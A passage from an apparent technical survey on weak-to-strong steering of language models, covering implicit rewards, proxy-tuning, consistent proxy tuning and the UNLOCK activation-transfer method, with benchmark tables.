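| General chat | New examples | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New examples | 97.1 | 97.2 |
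| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

In the fifth row, the implicit reward was almost perfect on its own kind of mathematics solution but little better than chance on solutions written differently.

To see how this can happen, suppose each response is a single token, and training can change only the vectors that the network uses to turn its internal state into logits, one vector per token. Raising the chosen token above the rejected one changes only those two tokens' vectors. The difference between the logits of any two other tokens stays the same, even if one of them means the same as the chosen token. By contrast, an explicit reward depends on the internal state after the model has read the response, and that state is often similar for responses with similar meanings.

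These results apply only partly to logit arithmetic. They compare implicit rewards with explicit ones, whereas the transfer error is the difference between a small model's implicit reward and a large model's. A directly fine-tuned large model also has an implicit reward, which may have the same flaws, and shared flaws don't count as transfer errors. The steered text is also less out-of-distribution for the small pair than a paraphrase would be, because the small aligned model would have written most of the same tokens. In the speed tests of emulated fine-tuning, the combined model accepted about 90% of the tokens that the small aligned model drafted.

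The studies also give little reason to blame implicit rewards for the weak scores on code and mathematics. Lin and colleagues didn't test either subject, and Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards learned from general chat did better than explicit rewards on both. The problem is more likely that the large model words its answers differently from the small model's training examples. The correction could then be close to zero, which does little damage, or it could favor worse tokens.

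### Knowledge that none of the models has

The decoder computes its probabilities only from three sets of logits. If none of the three models favours the correct answer over a wrong one, the combination can do so only by accident. Raising the strength doesn't help, because there is no preference for the correct answer to scale up.

At least one of the models must distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones. The knowledge can come from the small pair instead of the target model, as in the GPT-3.5 experiment, where the pair supplied information from recent news articles. The combined models can also give the right answer when none of them would by itself, as the Yo-Yo Ma example showed.

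Steering can, however, make a guess look like knowledge, because it can produce the form of a direct answer without adding evidence about the facts. Suppose the large base model gives "1955" a probability of 0.60 and the two cities 0.20 each, because it has no information about which city is correct. The small pair from the first version of the example multiplies the year's probability by 0.067 and each city's by 2.4. The steered model then names a city 96% of the time, and half of those answers are correct.

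Training a small model to decline questions it can't answer might not solve this, because the large model has different gaps in its knowledge. The steered model might then decline questions that the large model could answer.

### Training with the large model in the loop

*CPT* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced consistent proxy tuning, which trains the small expert to make the combined prediction correct rather than its own prediction.

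In the earlier example with an even split between replies A and B, an expert trained alone gave A a probability of 0.50, but the combined model gave A 0.90. In consistent proxy tuning, the expert would learn to give A only 0.10, which would be a poor prediction by itself but makes the combined probability exactly 0.50. Because the expert learns to correct this particular large model, it may be a bad choice for steering any other.

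He and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to steer Llama 2 13B on six datasets of trivia, multiple-choice questions and text classification. One of them, ARC-Challenge, consists of difficult school science questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | ARC-Challenge | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 13B untuned | 53.9 | 54.9 |
| 7B expert alone | 47.2 | 70.6 |
| 13B with proxy-tuning | 50.2 | 70.6 |
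| 13B with consistent proxy tuning | 55.9 | 73.0 |
| 13B tuned directly | 66.2 | 76.5 |

Ordinary proxy-tuning was no better on average than the small expert, and on ARC-Challenge it made the 13B model worse. Consistent proxy tuning beat both the expert and the untuned 13B model on every dataset, and closed about 40% of the average gap between ordinary proxy-tuning and direct tuning. The remaining gap suggests that a small expert can't represent everything the large model would have learned, even with the right training objective. Results on image classification were similar, with averages of 77.2% for ordinary proxy-tuning, 78.4% for consistent proxy tuning and 84.6% for direct tuning.

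The researchers also varied the weight on the difference between the large and small base models. When the weight was 0.2 in training and 2.0 in use, accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell to 32.1%, lower than either untuned model's. An expert trained with little influence from the large model can therefore combine badly with it.

The large model doesn't change during consistent training, so a developer can compute its logits for the training examples once and store them. The owner of a closed model would still have to provide the logits.

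Xie and colleagues predict most of these logits with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. They fit it to the large model's logits for a small set of training examples that differ in both content and the small base model's output. If a prediction is too uncertain while the expert trains, the program queries the large model instead.

The method performed well on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, even when the Gaussian process had learned from only two of the 8,551 examples. Two examples can't convey much about the large model's individual predictions. Xie and colleagues suggest that the process captures broad patterns in the logits, and that its errors act as noise that keeps the expert from overfitting the training data. If so, part of the improvement in their experiments has little to do with correcting the transfer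 error. All 11 of their datasets have a fixed set of answers, so the experiments don't show whether the method would help with long responses.

*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* trains the expert on preference pairs that include the large model's solutions. This requires only the large model's text, not its logits, but it raised the average score by just one point, so most of the transfer loss remained.

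### Transferring activations

A correction to the logits comes after the large model has finished its computation for each token. UNLOCK, a four-step method from Balasubramanian and colleagues, intervenes earlier, in the model's activations, which are the vectors of numbers that pass from layer to layer.

1. It runs a small base model and its post-trained version on a set of prompts, and averages the difference between their activations at each layer. The result is one direction per layer.
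2. It runs the small and large base models on the same prompts and fits a linear map from the main patterns in the small model's activations to those in the large model's.
3. It uses the map to translate the small model's directions into directions for the large model.
4. During generation, it adds these directions to the large model's activations at every layer and rescales the result to its original length.

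The translated direction can trigger computation in the large model that the small model couldn't perform. In an experiment with Gemma 2, Balasubramanian and colleagues extracted a direction for step-by-step reasoning from the 2B model, which solved only 13.3% of the arithmetic problems even when prompted to reason. Adding this direction to the 9B model raised its accuracy from 3.0% to 60.1% without the prompt. A direction from the 9B model helped the 2B model much less, raising its accuracy from 5.8% to 9.5%. They conclude that the method can bring out a dormant ability in the target model but can't add a missing one.

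They also transferred mathematical ability from the 4B version of Qwen3 to the 14B base model, with these results in per cent.

| | AGIEval Math | DeepMind Math | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B base | 61.1 | 78.8 | 34.7 | 29.0 |
| 14B base with UNLOCK | 71.3 | 82.4 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| 14B post-trained | 67.8 | 80.1 | 27.9 | 37.8 |
| 4B post-trained | 75.6 | 88.4 | 31.5 | 39.8 |

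The steered 14B model scored an average of 6.4 points higher than the 14B base model. It also beat the post-trained 14B model on three of the four tests, but this is weaker evidence for the method because the post-trained 14B model did worse than the post-trained 4B model on every test, which suggests that something in the test conditions lowered its scores. The post-trained 4B model also beat the steered 14B model on three tests.

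UNLOCK doesn't run the small models during generation, and the models don't need to share a vocabulary. But it requires access to the large model's activations, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. The directions come from unlabelled prompts, but the researchers tuned the strength and other settings on a separate development set of problems with known answers. A fixed direction for each layer carries far less information than a logit difference that changes with every token, so it seems better suited to triggering a general habit than to passing on specific facts. The main results don't include proxy-tuning on the same models, so they don't show how much of the transfer error UNLOCK avoids.
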